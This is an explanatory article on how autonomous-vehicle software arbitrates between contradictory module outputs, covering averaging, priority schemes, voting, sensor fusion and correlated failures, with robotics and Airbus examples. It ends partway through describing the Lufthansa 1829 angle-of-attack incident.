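# How self-driving cars resolve contradictory instructions from their own modules

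## Where the parts of a self-driving car can contradict each other

The software in a self-driving car uses sensor data to work out a path, and it operates the steering, brakes and motor. It consists of modules, each with one job, such as detecting objects or planning a path, and a modern car has a great many of them. Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026), in *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, describe a driving computer at Sony Honda Mobility whose two main chips each run more than 50 software components at once.

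Modules with overlapping jobs sometimes produce outputs that contradict each other or that the car cannot follow at the same time. Because a car has only one steering angle and one speed at any moment, a component called the arbiter has to decide within a fraction of a second which output the car follows. Designing or evaluating an arbiter requires knowing which conflicts it must resolve, and these depend on how the car turns sensor readings into movement.

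### From sensor to steering

A self-driving car usually turns sensor data into driving commands in five stages. Cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and lidar (which does so with laser pulses) sense the surroundings. Perception turns their signals into a description of lanes and objects, with a position and speed for each object. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides planning into two steps. One module picks a behaviour, such as staying in the lane or changing to the left, and another computes a matching trajectory, which is a planned path with the time at which the car reaches each point on it. Control then computes the steering, throttle and brake commands that keep the car on the trajectory.

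On the Sony Honda computer, a trajectory has 50 points spaced a tenth of a second apart, covering five seconds of driving, and the processing chain runs every 100 milliseconds. In controlled scenarios, Saito and colleagues measured an average of 296 milliseconds from the camera shutter to the finished plan, during which a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) travels 7.4 m. Dense traffic could make this delay vary more.

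Delays of this size can produce apparent contradictions. The cameras on this computer deliver an image every 33 milliseconds and the lidar delivers a scan every 50. Another vehicle moving at 25 m/s travels 1.25 m in 50 milliseconds, so two working sensors can report different positions for it because they measured at different moments. The Sony Honda design triggers the cameras and the lidar together and tags all data on the main chain with the time of the front camera's exposure. It merges only data with the same tag, and it shifts the results of slower auxiliary modules to that time by assuming constant velocity. A system needs a step like this before it searches for conflicts, or many of those it finds will only be differences in timing.

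### Modules, channels and end-to-end models

In a modular system, engineers define what each stage hands to the next. Saito and colleagues write that carmakers still build this way because separate teams and suppliers can each develop a part, a new sensor or regulation can be handled by adding a module, and ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, is written for components with requirements that engineers can verify one at a time. The hand-overs are also the weak point. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a perception module may do well on detection scores that have little to do with what the planner needs.

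A channel is a chain of modules that can produce a driving plan on its own, from sensors to trajectory. Some cars have two or more, so that one can drive when another fails. Identical channels would be of limited use, because one cause, such as fog or a fault in their shared software, would make several fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they make the channels different to guard against it. But channels that fail on different occasions will also disagree on those occasions. Törngren and colleagues asked what to do when two such channels disagree, and found that the safety reports General Motors and Waymo had published by 2018 gave little detail on this.

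An end-to-end model is one learned network that turns sensor data into a trajectory, with few or no hand-written steps between. Guan and colleagues point out that many current models keep internal structure, such as a map of occupied space. These models are still end-to-end because training tunes every part towards the final plan. A car with only one such network has no second channel to contradict it, but the ambiguity of the road still shows up in the network's output. *WZPlanner* (2026), a planner for road works, produces a set of candidate curves, each with a probability, and its training data keep both alternatives where a scene allows two. A separate route planner then picks one of the curves.

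Whether such a network should drive alone is disputed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, argued that the end-to-end approach is neither necessary nor sufficient, mainly because its mistakes are hard to correct one by one and its trade-offs are hard for a regulator to inspect. They lead Mobileye, which sells a competing design, and their evidence on performance is three years old. Still, companies that have adopted end-to-end driving often keep a second software stack alongside it. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software, which runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as an end-to-end stack for core driving with a classical safety stack in parallel.

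Saito and colleagues show a frame from a real drive with this arrangement in which the modular path's trajectory continues straight while the end-to-end trajectory slows and turns right. Both trajectories reach the same component in the same cycle. The car normally follows the end-to-end trajectory. The modular path monitors adherence to the navigation route and traffic rules, and the car switches to it when the end-to-end trajectory departs from them. The two paths share a perception block, so an error there can affect both, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate channels would be. The frame shows that such conflicts happen on the road but not how often, and a scene-by-scene comparison is still under way.

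### Why the car cannot simply switch itself off

When a car has an attentive driver, the simplest response to an internal contradiction is for the automation to disengage and leave the driving to the driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, and up to Level 2 the driver is the fallback. A fallback is the plan or channel the car uses when the preferred one fails or a checker rejects it. A checker, which Mobileye calls the guardian, accepts or rejects plans without having to make them. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses a lane-keeping system to show how much relying on the driver simplifies the engineering. The designer limits the steering force to prevent a violent swerve and leaves milder errors for the driver to correct. NVIDIA's two stacks currently have this protection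 because their architecture supports advanced Level 2 functions, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*.

From Level 3 upwards, the car loses this protection because the driver may look elsewhere or there is no driver. The framework of Werling and colleagues comes from BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their sample specification, the car prompts the driver to take over when, for instance, it starts to rain or the jam clears. The car makes a controlled stop in its lane if the driver does not respond within a set time, or if the car detects a condition that makes it unsafe to continue.

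Even that stop needs working perception, steering and brakes. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) therefore requires vehicle guidance to be fail-operational, which means able to keep driving safely for a limited time after a failure instead of switching off. Steiner, in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars*, requires the same of self-driving cars in general. The car uses the time to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, for when it cannot continue the trip safely. Where it stops also matters, because stopping on the spot can be dangerous in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel, as Törngren and colleagues point out. An arbiter faced with two contradictory plans therefore cannot avoid risk by choosing neither, since a car travelling at 25 m/s keeps moving while the arbiter does nothing.

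### Five kinds of conflict

| Kind of conflict | Example | True answer, or a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: is something there? | The radar reports a stationary object in the lane and the camera reports an empty lane. | A true answer exists now. |
| Prediction: what will it do? | One module expects a car on the side road to yield and another expects it to pull out. | A true answer comes later, and it depends partly on what the self-driving car does. |
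| Manoeuvre: left or right, go or wait? | One channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right. | A choice, as long as both plans are safe. |
| Authority: whose command counts? | The driving computer holds its speed while the car's own emergency brake commands a full stop, or a human turns the wheel. | A choice, which designers make in advance as a rule of precedence. |
| Time: the new plan or the one under way? | The car has begun to move left when the next cycle produces a plan to the right. | A choice, unless new information shows that one of the plans is unsafe. |

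The last column follows the distinction between perception and driving decisions that underlies Mobileye's safety methodology. Perception has a ground truth. Two people asked whether there is a car ahead will give the same answer, so a company can count the errors, and fewer errors make a car both safer and better. People can disagree about driving decisions. At an intersection, one person may yield for safety while another takes the right of way to avoid blocking traffic. The safer decision is also not always the better one. On a residential road lined with parked cars, the safest speed is a crawl, in case a child runs out, but nobody drives that slowly. Mobileye concludes that regulators must define how much risk is reasonable, as speed limits already do in part.

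This distinction has borderline cases. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of Mobileye slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, lists streets that could have one lane or two as a case of true uncertainty for a perception network. And some driving decisions, such as a trajectory that runs into a wall, are wrong by anyone's judgement. The distinction still works well as a first sort because it shows where more evidence would help. A third sensor may settle whether an object is there, but not whether the car should be bold at intersections.

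Conflicts of fact are unavoidable. Werling and colleagues state that no current perception system can detect with certainty every pedestrian within 50 m with a distance error of at most 1 m. A sensor can miss a real hazard or raise a false alarm by reporting one that isn't there. When the radar reports an object and the camera does not, either the camera has missed it or the radar has raised a false alarm. Some designs deliberately set up such comparisons. Mobileye runs a camera-only subsystem alongside one that uses lidar and radar, and *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) pairs an AI-based perception path with a simpler path without AI.

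A disagreement about facts often reaches the arbiter as a conflict between commands. The Mobileye slides describe a car that follows another vehicle using three sensors, some of which call for strong braking while others do not. This looks like a choice between two manoeuvres, but the sensors disagree about the vehicle in front, and a designer who treated that as a matter of preference would discard a factual answer. The slides propose settling it by majority vote (two out of three), which follows whatever at least two of the three channels agree on.

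Prediction is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of choice, and Mobileye groups it with driving decisions because the future depends on what the car does. If the self-driving car edges forward at the intersection, the other driver, who would otherwise have gone, may yield. Two prediction modules can therefore contradict each other and both be right if they assume different plans for the car. When modules disagree about a manoeuvre, it may be unclear even in hindsight which was right. Guan and colleagues give the example of an unprotected turn, one without its own traffic signal, where a vehicle may wait, creep or proceed depending on subtle cues.

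When two channels can command the same brakes, designers must decide beforehand which one has authority, because establishing that one channel has failed does not settle who should then brake. In the design of Törngren and colleagues, a nominal channel drives while a simpler supervisor channel monitors it and takes over after a critical error. Giving the supervisor simpler, more defensive perception might compensate for some of the nominal channel's missed detections, but Törngren and colleagues warn that false alarms could create new hazards. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes two channels, each with its own brakes and steering. The fallback channel can also command the primary brakes and steering, which are more capable, so the design includes a priority system.

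A single channel can also contradict its own earlier output. FrenetiX, one of the planners examined in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), computes a new trajectory in every cycle, even when the situation doesn't call for a different one. Most new trajectories differ only trivially from the previous one. The paper's test tool therefore adds up the distances between the car's predicted positions under the old and new trajectories, and registers a change of plan only when the sum exceeds a threshold. Larger changes can be harmful if they keep reversing. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) warns that when a car chooses its behaviour by a threshold, such as a minimum clearance for overtaking, lidar errors can make it switch rapidly back and forth between behaviours. A guard against this is called hysteresis,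 which means that the car switches away from its current choice only when the alternative has a clear or lasting advantage.

### A running example

A car 2 m wide travels at 25 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, also 2 m wide, directly in its path. The road is free on both sides. One channel plans to pass with the car's centre 2.5 m to the left of the obstacle's centre, and another plans to pass 2.5 m to the right.

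Half the car's width plus half the obstacle's width is 2 m, so each plan leaves a gap of 0.5 m. The car hits the obstacle on any trajectory that brings their centres within less than 2 m of each other sideways. Averaging the two plans would steer the car into the middle of the obstacle.

Both channels correctly detect the obstacle, its position and that it is not moving, and the car could safely follow either plan from start to finish. A better camera would not help the arbiter, because there is no error to find. But the car has to pass on one side, and in every 100-millisecond planning cycle it gets 2.5 m closer to the obstacle and both channels issue a new plan.

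## Which outputs can be averaged and which must be chosen between

An arbiter can safely average two acceptable outputs when the set of acceptable outputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members lies entirely inside the set. If *a* and *b* belong to a convex set, so does λ*a* + (1 − λ)*b* for every λ between 0 and 1. The same holds for weighted averages of three or more members, provided that no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

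In the running example, the car is safe if its centre is at least 2 m to the left or right of the obstacle's centre. A forbidden strip 4 m wide separates these two regions, so the set of safe positions is not convex. The left region is convex by itself, so if two channels both plan to pass on the left, one at 2.5 m and the other at 3 m, the car can follow their average of 2.75 m. An arbiter can therefore sort the plans by the side on which they pass each obstacle, choose a side, and average only the plans for that side.

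The average of a safe plan and an unsafe one can be unsafe even when the set of safe plans is convex.

### Averaging several measurements of one quantity

Averaging works well when several sensors measure the same quantity, because their errors scatter around the true value. More precise sensors should count for more, so the usual weight is a sensor's precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation (the typical size of its error).

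Suppose the radar measures a distance of 40 m to the car ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the camera measures 41.5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. Their precisions (inverse variances) are 4 and 1, so the weighted average is (4 × 40 + 1 × 41.5) / 5 = 40.3 m. Its standard deviation is 1/√5, or about 0.45 m, slightly lower than the radar's. This gain depends on the two errors being independent. If a wrong time stamp shifts both measurements in the same direction, the average keeps the shift, and 0.45 m understates the error.

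The car must remove outliers before averaging. If a second radar with a standard deviation of 0.5 m picks up a reflection and reports 12 m, the average of the three falls to 27.7 m, where no sensor has detected anything. A simple filter compares each measurement with the distance expected from the previous cycle and rejects it if the gap exceeds, say, three standard deviations. But the 12 m reading could also come from a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, so the filter should keep the reading while excluding it from the average for the car ahead. Other methods, such as majority voting, can then settle the yes-or-no question of whether anything is at 12 m.

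Angles can't always be averaged as ordinary numbers, even when they describe the same quantity. The ordinary average of the headings 359° and 1° is 180°, the opposite of the correct heading, 0°. Averaging the two headings as arrows of equal length gives 0°.

### Averages that pass through a forbidden region

Let *w* be the weight on the plan to pass the obstacle on the right, with offsets to the right counted as positive. The averaged offset is 2.5*w* − 2.5(1 − *w*), or 5*w* − 2.5 metres. Equal weights give 0 m, which is the middle of the obstacle. A 70 to 30 weighting favouring the right gives 1 m, and half the car's width still hits the obstacle. One side needs 90% of the weight to reach 2 m, where the car passes with no gap. At 95% the gap is 0.25 m, half of what the car would get by following either plan alone.

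So averaging the plans still fails when they are weighted by confidence. If the evidence justifies 70% confidence in the right-hand plan, the arbiter should select that plan unchanged.

The forbidden region can also be a period of time. For example, another vehicle might occupy a junction 50 m ahead between 4 and 6 seconds from now. One plan brings the car to the junction in 3 seconds, at 16.7 m/s, and the other in 8 seconds, at 6.25 m/s. Both are safe if we ignore the vehicles' lengths. Averaging the two speeds gives about 11.5 m/s, which brings the car to the junction in about 4.4 seconds, while the other vehicle is still there. Both plans follow the same line on the map, so an arbiter that compared only their paths would find no conflict.

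Unequal weights can avoid the collision here, but the safe weights depend on what the arbiter averages. When it averages speeds, the car arrives at the wrong time if the faster plan has between 20% and 60% of the weight. When it averages arrival times, the dangerous range is 40% to 80%. Giving the faster plan 70% of the weight is therefore safe when the arbiter averages speeds but unsafe when it averages arrival times.

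### Steering from one plan and braking from another

A different error arises when an arbiter takes the steering from one plan and the braking from another. Suppose one plan brakes in a straight line at 7 m/s², and another swerves without braking and needs 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Braking and cornering draw on the same grip and act at right angles, so doing both requires √(7² + 6²), or about 9.2 m/s². With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the tyres can supply only about 0.8 × 9.81, or 7.8 m/s². The car therefore slides, even though either plan alone would have been within the limit.

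This error arose because the arbiter treated steering and braking as independent. The convexity test would not have detected it, because the accelerations the tyres can supply form a disc, which is convex. Averaging the two plans would give 3.5 m/s² of braking and 3 m/s² of cornering, a combined acceleration of 4.6 m/s². The tyres could supply that, but the car might then neither stop in time nor get around the obstacle.

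Speed and curvature depend on each other because cornering acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius of the curve. A curve with a 40 m radius requires 2.5 m/s² at 10 m/s and 15.6 m/s² at 25 m/s. Kaminka writes in *Command and Behavior Fusion*, a set of lecture slides on robot control, that compromises must be "package deals". Otherwise the robot follows one module on speed and another on heading.

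### Fixed priorities and summed forces in early robots

Robotics researchers met these problems in the 1980s, when they began to build mobile robots from modules that worked in parallel. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed fixed priorities in a design called the subsumption architecture. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander, and another makes it explore places that look reachable. A higher layer can replace signals inside a lower one with its own. The lower layer keeps running, and if the higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower layer's output goes through.

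Ranking modules by priority prevents an unacceptable compromise between their commands, because only one command reaches the wheels. It also discards information, as Kaminka shows with two modules. The obstacle-avoidance module allows headings from 20° to 160° and prefers 90°. The goal-seeking module allows −30° to 30° and prefers 0°. Whichever module has priority, the robot takes a heading that the other rules out. Averaging the preferred headings gives 45°, which the goal-seeking module also rules out. Any heading between 20° and 30° falls within both ranges, but the arbiter cannot find it if each module sends only its preferred heading.

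Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, let all modules act at once. Each motor schema, a small module for one behaviour such as staying on a path or avoiding an obstacle, produces a velocity vector, and the robot follows the sum. This makes it easy to add a behaviour, and the robot has to compute the vectors only for its current position. Brooks's subsumption architecture also adds vectors in places. Its obstacle-avoiding module treats each point that the sonar detects as a repelling force, adds these forces to the desired heading, and moves the robot only if the sum is large enough.

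Commands that are added together can cancel out. Arkin acknowledges that summed fields can have dead spots where a robot becomes stranded, and describes a robot on a sidewalk that an obstacle blocks completely. When the robot's speed drops to zero, the schema for staying on the path detects this and weakens its own pull, so the robot can leave the sidewalk, go around the obstacle and return. In a corridor, the same schema must not weaken its pull, or the robot would hit the wall, so the robot stops and passes the problem to a higher-level planner. Cancelled commands usually leave a slow robot standing still, but a car moving at 25 m/s continues straight ahead if its commands to steer left and right cancel out.

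Arkin's design also lets the strength of the repulsion depend on how certain the robot is that the obstacle exists. Without limits, this would produce another harmful compromise in the running example. If the car were half certain of the obstacle and made half of the 2.5 m swerve, it would move only 1.25 m, hitting the obstacle if it is real and swerving needlessly if it is not. Arkin partly guards against this by having the robot err towards safety when an event could be fatal, even if its perception is very uncertain.

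### Votes on every option

In the 1990s, Julio Rosenblatt at Carnegie Mellon University developed an arbiter for vehicles that combined road following, obstacle avoidance and cross-country driving. *DAMN: Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes the arbiter as choosing an action "without the need to average commands". Each module, called a behaviour, rates all available commands instead of sending just one.

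For steering, each behaviour gives every possible curvature (1 divided by the turning radius) a vote between −1 and +1. The obstacle-avoidance behaviour votes for clear arcs and against arcs that lead to a collision, most strongly where the impact would come soonest. It also votes, less strongly, against near misses. A behaviour that favours a particular curvature gives it the highest vote and gives progressively lower votes to those on either side.

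The arbiter multiplies each behaviour's votes by a weight, with all weights adding up to 1, and sums the results for each curvature. It then smooths the totals by mixing each one with its neighbours, and finds the highest. To avoid being limited to the listed curvatures, it fits a parabola through the highest total and its two neighbours, and sends the curvature at the parabola's peak to the vehicle.

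Behaviours can vote at different rates, from ten times a second to once every ten seconds, and the arbiter uses the latest votes from each. One behaviour votes against turning the opposite way from the current turn, which reduces oscillation between options. In the running example, it would also break a tie between left and right in favour of the side the car is already turning towards.

The choice of weights can change which heading the robot takes. In Kaminka's example with four headings, the obstacle-avoiding module gives 30° a score of +30 and 160° a score of +60, while the goal-seeking module gives them +10 and −30. The totals are +40 and +30, so the robot turns to 30°. If a nearby obstacle doubles the first module's weight and halves the second's, the totals become +65 and +105, and the robot turns to 160°. DAMN seems to have been less sensitive to the weights in practice. It reached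 its goals and avoided obstacles with weights of 0.75 for obstacle avoidance and 0.25 for goal seeking, and also with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

No behaviour has a veto in a weighted sum. If obstacle avoidance has a weight of 0.4 and votes −1 on an arc, while two other behaviours have weights of 0.3 each and vote +1, the arc still scores +0.2. In Kaminka's slides, scores can go as low as minus infinity, which would forbid a command. A car's arbiter needs an equivalent, such as removing every colliding option before it counts the votes.

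DAMN handles speed separately. Each speed behaviour submits the highest speed that meets its own constraint, and the arbiter takes the lowest of these. This works as long as every speed below a limit is also safe, which is not the case at the junction. A car that would have crossed ahead of the other vehicle at 16.7 m/s takes 4.5 seconds to reach the junction if a behaviour limits it to 11 m/s, and the junction is then occupied. Many of DAMN's speed behaviours account for the chosen turn, which guards against taking the curve too fast, but they would also need to account for the timing of other traffic.

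Rosenblatt's thesis of the same name (1997) adds a second kind of input, in which a behaviour rates possible states of the world, such as where the vehicle might end up, and the arbiter works out the action. For the junction, a behaviour could rate position and time together, giving a low score to being in the junction between 4 and 6 seconds from now, whatever speed led to it.

### How smoothing can bring averaging back

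In one published example of DAMN, one behaviour votes most strongly for a curvature of 0.040 (a turn of 25 m radius) and another for 0.000 (straight ahead). The highest vote total is at 0.035, and after smoothing and interpolation the command is 0.033, a turn of about 30 m radius. The arbiter has picked the highest total, as designed, but the votes taper off broadly enough that this total falls between the two preferred curvatures.

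Averaging the paths preferred by two behaviours is a sensible compromise on open ground. If the behaviours disagree because there is a tree between those paths, the average may steer the car into the tree.

Two equal bell-shaped curves, when added, form a single peak halfway between them if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Suppose the votes in the running example form such curves over the car's sideways position, centred 2.5 m to the left and 2.5 m to the right, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. The total still has two peaks, but they are now about 2.2 m from the middle, which cuts the gap to the obstacle from 0.5 m to 0.2 m. Smoothing with another bell curve of 2 m increases each curve's standard deviation to about 2.8 m, and the peaks merge into one exactly on the obstacle.

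Votes against hitting the obstacle are meant to prevent this, but smoothing weakens them too. The table uses five steering options, with an obstacle straight ahead and no room for hard turns. Narrow smoothing keeps 60% of each option's own value and adds 20% of each neighbour's. Wide smoothing keeps 40% and adds 30%.

| | Hard left | Soft left | Straight | Soft right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
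| Total before smoothing | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| After narrow smoothing | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| After wide smoothing | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

With wide smoothing, the arbiter steers straight into the obstacle. The risk is greatest when the obstacle is far away, because it blocks only a narrow range of curvatures. An arc moves the car sideways by roughly half its curvature times the square of the distance. To clear the obstacle by the required 2 m, the car needs a curvature of 0.04 if the obstacle is 10 m away but only 0.0016 if it is 50 m away. DAMN's steering options run from −0.125 to +0.125, so at 50 m the obstacle blocks little more than 1% of that range. The fitted parabola is much less of a problem, since its peak is never more than half a step from the steering option with the highest total. Checking the final command against the obstacles again is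 a simple safeguard against both problems.

Blending is still useful for avoiding sudden jumps between behaviours. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, the 2026 paper that describes the risk of rapid switching at thresholds, fuses commands continuously instead. However, the blended command falls between the behaviours' separate commands, so it is safe only if the commands in that range are safe.

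### Why a trained network can aim for the obstacle

A learned planner can average conflicting options even without an arbiter. Suppose engineers train a network on recordings of human drivers in the running example, half of whom pass 2.5 m to the left of the obstacle's centre and half 2.5 m to the right. The network outputs one sideways offset, and training minimises the squared difference between that offset and the driver's. An output of 0 m is always off by 2.5 m, for an average squared error of 6.25 m². An output of 2.5 m to the right matches the driver half the time and is off by 5 m the other half, for an average of 12.5 m². Training therefore favours an offset of 0 m, which steers the car into the middle of the obstacle, even though every driver went around it.

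This happens because the mean always minimises squared error. If 70% of drivers pass on the left, the best output is 1 m to the left, which causes the same collision as an arbiter that weights the two plans 70 to 30. More data or a larger network would only reproduce that mean more accurately. Minimising absolute error instead gives the median, which here is a safe 2.5 m to the left. If drivers split evenly, however, every offset between the two plans scores equally well, including 0 m.

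Averaging left and right paths is a problem only when the input doesn't determine which side the car will take. Once the car has moved clearly to one side, nearly all recordings of similar situations continue on that side, so their mean is a reasonable plan. The danger is greatest on the approach, before the car has moved to either side.

DAMN already contained part of the solution. One of its behaviours was ALVINN, a neural network for road following that rated many steering directions instead of outputting just one. Engineers trained it to produce a bell-shaped curve of ratings around the correct direction. If they had trained such a network on drivers who split evenly between two well-separated directions, minimising squared error would have pushed it towards two humps, each half the usual height. Averaging the ratings would therefore have preserved both options, whereas averaging the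 directions would have produced a single direction between them.

Many current networks output several complete trajectories, each with a probability. A common training method compares all of these trajectories with the one the human driver took and corrects only the closest. A trajectory near the left-hand path is therefore adjusted to match drivers who went left and is not pulled towards those who went right. The network also learns how often each trajectory is the closest. In the running example, where 70% of drivers go left, it would ideally output one trajectory on each side, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

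This method doesn't train a candidate that is never the closest. If a network has only two candidates for three manoeuvres, such as going left, going right and stopping, one candidate may have to represent a mixture of two manoeuvres. If a later module averaged the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, it would produce the 1 m offset again.

*WZPlanner*, the 2026 planner for road works, leaves the choice between its candidate curves to a separate route planner, much as DAMN divided the work between its behaviours and its arbiter.

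### Adding two pilots' commands

Airbus airliners already combine commands by arithmetic. Each of the two pilots of an A320 has a sidestick, and the sticks are not mechanically linked. When both pilots move their sticks at once, the flight computers add the two signals, up to the maximum that one stick could command, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Adding the signals lets either pilot command a full deflection while the other stick is at rest, whereas averaging would halve it. But opposite commands cancel whether they are added or averaged.

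The aircraft also lets the pilots choose which stick has control. Either pilot can press a button to deactivate the other stick, and if both press, the last to press gets control. When both sticks are in use, two green lights come on and a recorded voice announces "DUAL INPUT".

AirAsia flight 8501, an A320, crashed in the Karimata Strait on 28 December 2014. After an electrical interruption, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft rolled left, reaching 54° before the first officer responded. He then pulled back on his stick, and the aircraft climbed steeply and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. Indonesian investigators (KNKT) found that, on average, from the loss of the autopilot to the second stall warning, the first officer pulled almost fully back while the captain pushed slightly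 forward. The sum of their inputs was a nose-up command. The cockpit recording contains no "DUAL INPUT" message, because the stall warning suppressed it.

One pilot's command was right and the other's was wrong, and because the two were added, the larger one prevailed. This differs from a case where the captain and first officer each had a good plan, with a forbidden region between the two. AVweb's *Air Asia Report*, a news summary of the findings, lists the conflicting inputs and the captain's failure to take over among the reasons the recovery failed.

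Adding the two sticks' signals together probably explains little about how the stall began. The recorder shows only about two seconds of input from the captain's stick before the second stall warning, and continuous input from both sticks started roughly twelve seconds after that warning. Until then the first officer was mostly flying alone, while the captain gave ambiguous orders such as "pull down". During the attempted recovery, the button could have given one pilot sole control, but this would have helped only if that pilot was the captain.

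## What to do when sensors disagree about what is there

When sensors disagree about whether there is an obstacle in the lane, the arbiter needs a rule that turns their reports into one answer. It can brake if any sensor reports an obstacle, brake only if all of them do, or follow the majority. Averaging doesn't work for a yes-or-no question like this, because braking at half strength may still end in a collision if the obstacle is real, and it startles the driver behind if it isn't.

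Each rule strikes a different balance between misses and false alarms. The Mobileye paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls false alarms "ghosts" and says they can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard at speed for no reason may have another car close behind it.

### Any, all or a majority

Suppose each of three sensors misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in 1 decision in 10,000, and their errors are independent. If *m* is the miss rate, the any-sensor rule misses a hazard only when all three sensors miss it, with probability *m*³. The all-sensors rule misses it when at least one sensor does, with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)³, or about 3*m*. Majority vote misses it when at least two sensors do, with probability 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³, or about 3*m*². For false alarms, the false-alarm rate replaces *m*, and the formulas for the any-sensor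 and all-sensors rules are swapped.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses, independent errors | Misses if 1% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Brake if any sensor reports | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Brake only if all report | 1 in 1 trillion | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Majority vote | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 1 million | 13 in 1 million |

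A car that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Under the any-sensor rule, with false alarms in 3 decisions out of 10,000, it would brake for nothing about 11 times an hour. Under majority vote, it would do so about once in 900 hours. Real false alarms tend to last for several cycles, because the same metal sign keeps reflecting the radar, so there would be fewer separate events under both rules, but the ratio between them would still be large.

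Whether majority vote is the right choice depends on how likely an obstacle is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If only one of the three sensors reports an obstacle, either the other two have missed it (1 in a million) or that one has raised a false alarm (1 in 10,000). A single report is therefore 100 times more likely when the lane is empty than when there is an obstacle. Two reports are 100,000 times more likely when there is an obstacle. If the odds of an obstacle are 1 to 10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake for two reports but not for one, as it would under majority vote. Outside a school, the odds might be 1 to 100 and a miss 100,000 times as bad, in which case the car should brake for even a single report.

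### When several sensors fail together

The last column of the table shows how much the miss rates depend on the sensors failing independently. If 1% of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as fog, all three sensors miss the same hazard 1 time in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the any-sensor rule's miss rate when errors are independent. A fourth sensor would help only if the shared cause did not affect it. The any-sensor rule also loses most of its advantage over majority vote, since it misses 10 hazards in a million and majority vote misses 13, and it still raises far more false alarms.

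Sensors can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some scenes are hard for all of them. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of hazards in the hardest 1% of scenes and 0.05% in the rest. Its overall miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000. Even if the sensors' errors are independent within each scene, a majority vote misses about 73 hazards in a million, nearly all of them in the hard scenes. It would miss about 3 in a million if every scene were equally hard.

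Separate development does not guarantee independent failures either. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

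The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with only about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight failed together. About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision.

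Knight and Leveson stress that their result comes from one problem and may not extend to others. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They add that voting may still improve reliability, though by less than the independence formula predicts. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. Correlated failures matter again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of one specification. Versions from the same model share its training, so there is little reason to expect them to fail independently.

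All 27 programs received identical input, so the experiment applies most directly to software channels that process the same sensor data. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles, which removes some shared causes of failure, but their software can still share maps, training labels or a false assumption about where pedestrians cross. *The Safety Shell* (2023) simulated driving systems in which a fault affected two channels at once. Collisions increased in designs that had only those two channels, and adding a third clearly helped, even though that channel had its own limitations.

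### Two frozen sensors against a working one

When two of three sensors share an error, a voting system can reject the correct reading. Something close to this happened on 5 November 2014 to an Airbus A321 carrying 109 people. BFU (2015), the German accident investigators' interim report, describes the flight, and Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* identifies it as Lufthansa 1829 from Bilbao to Munich.

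The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. Each had a small vane that turned with the airflow. About eight minutes after take-off, two of the vanes froze and their recorded values stayed at 4.2° and 4.6°, while the third vane kept working.

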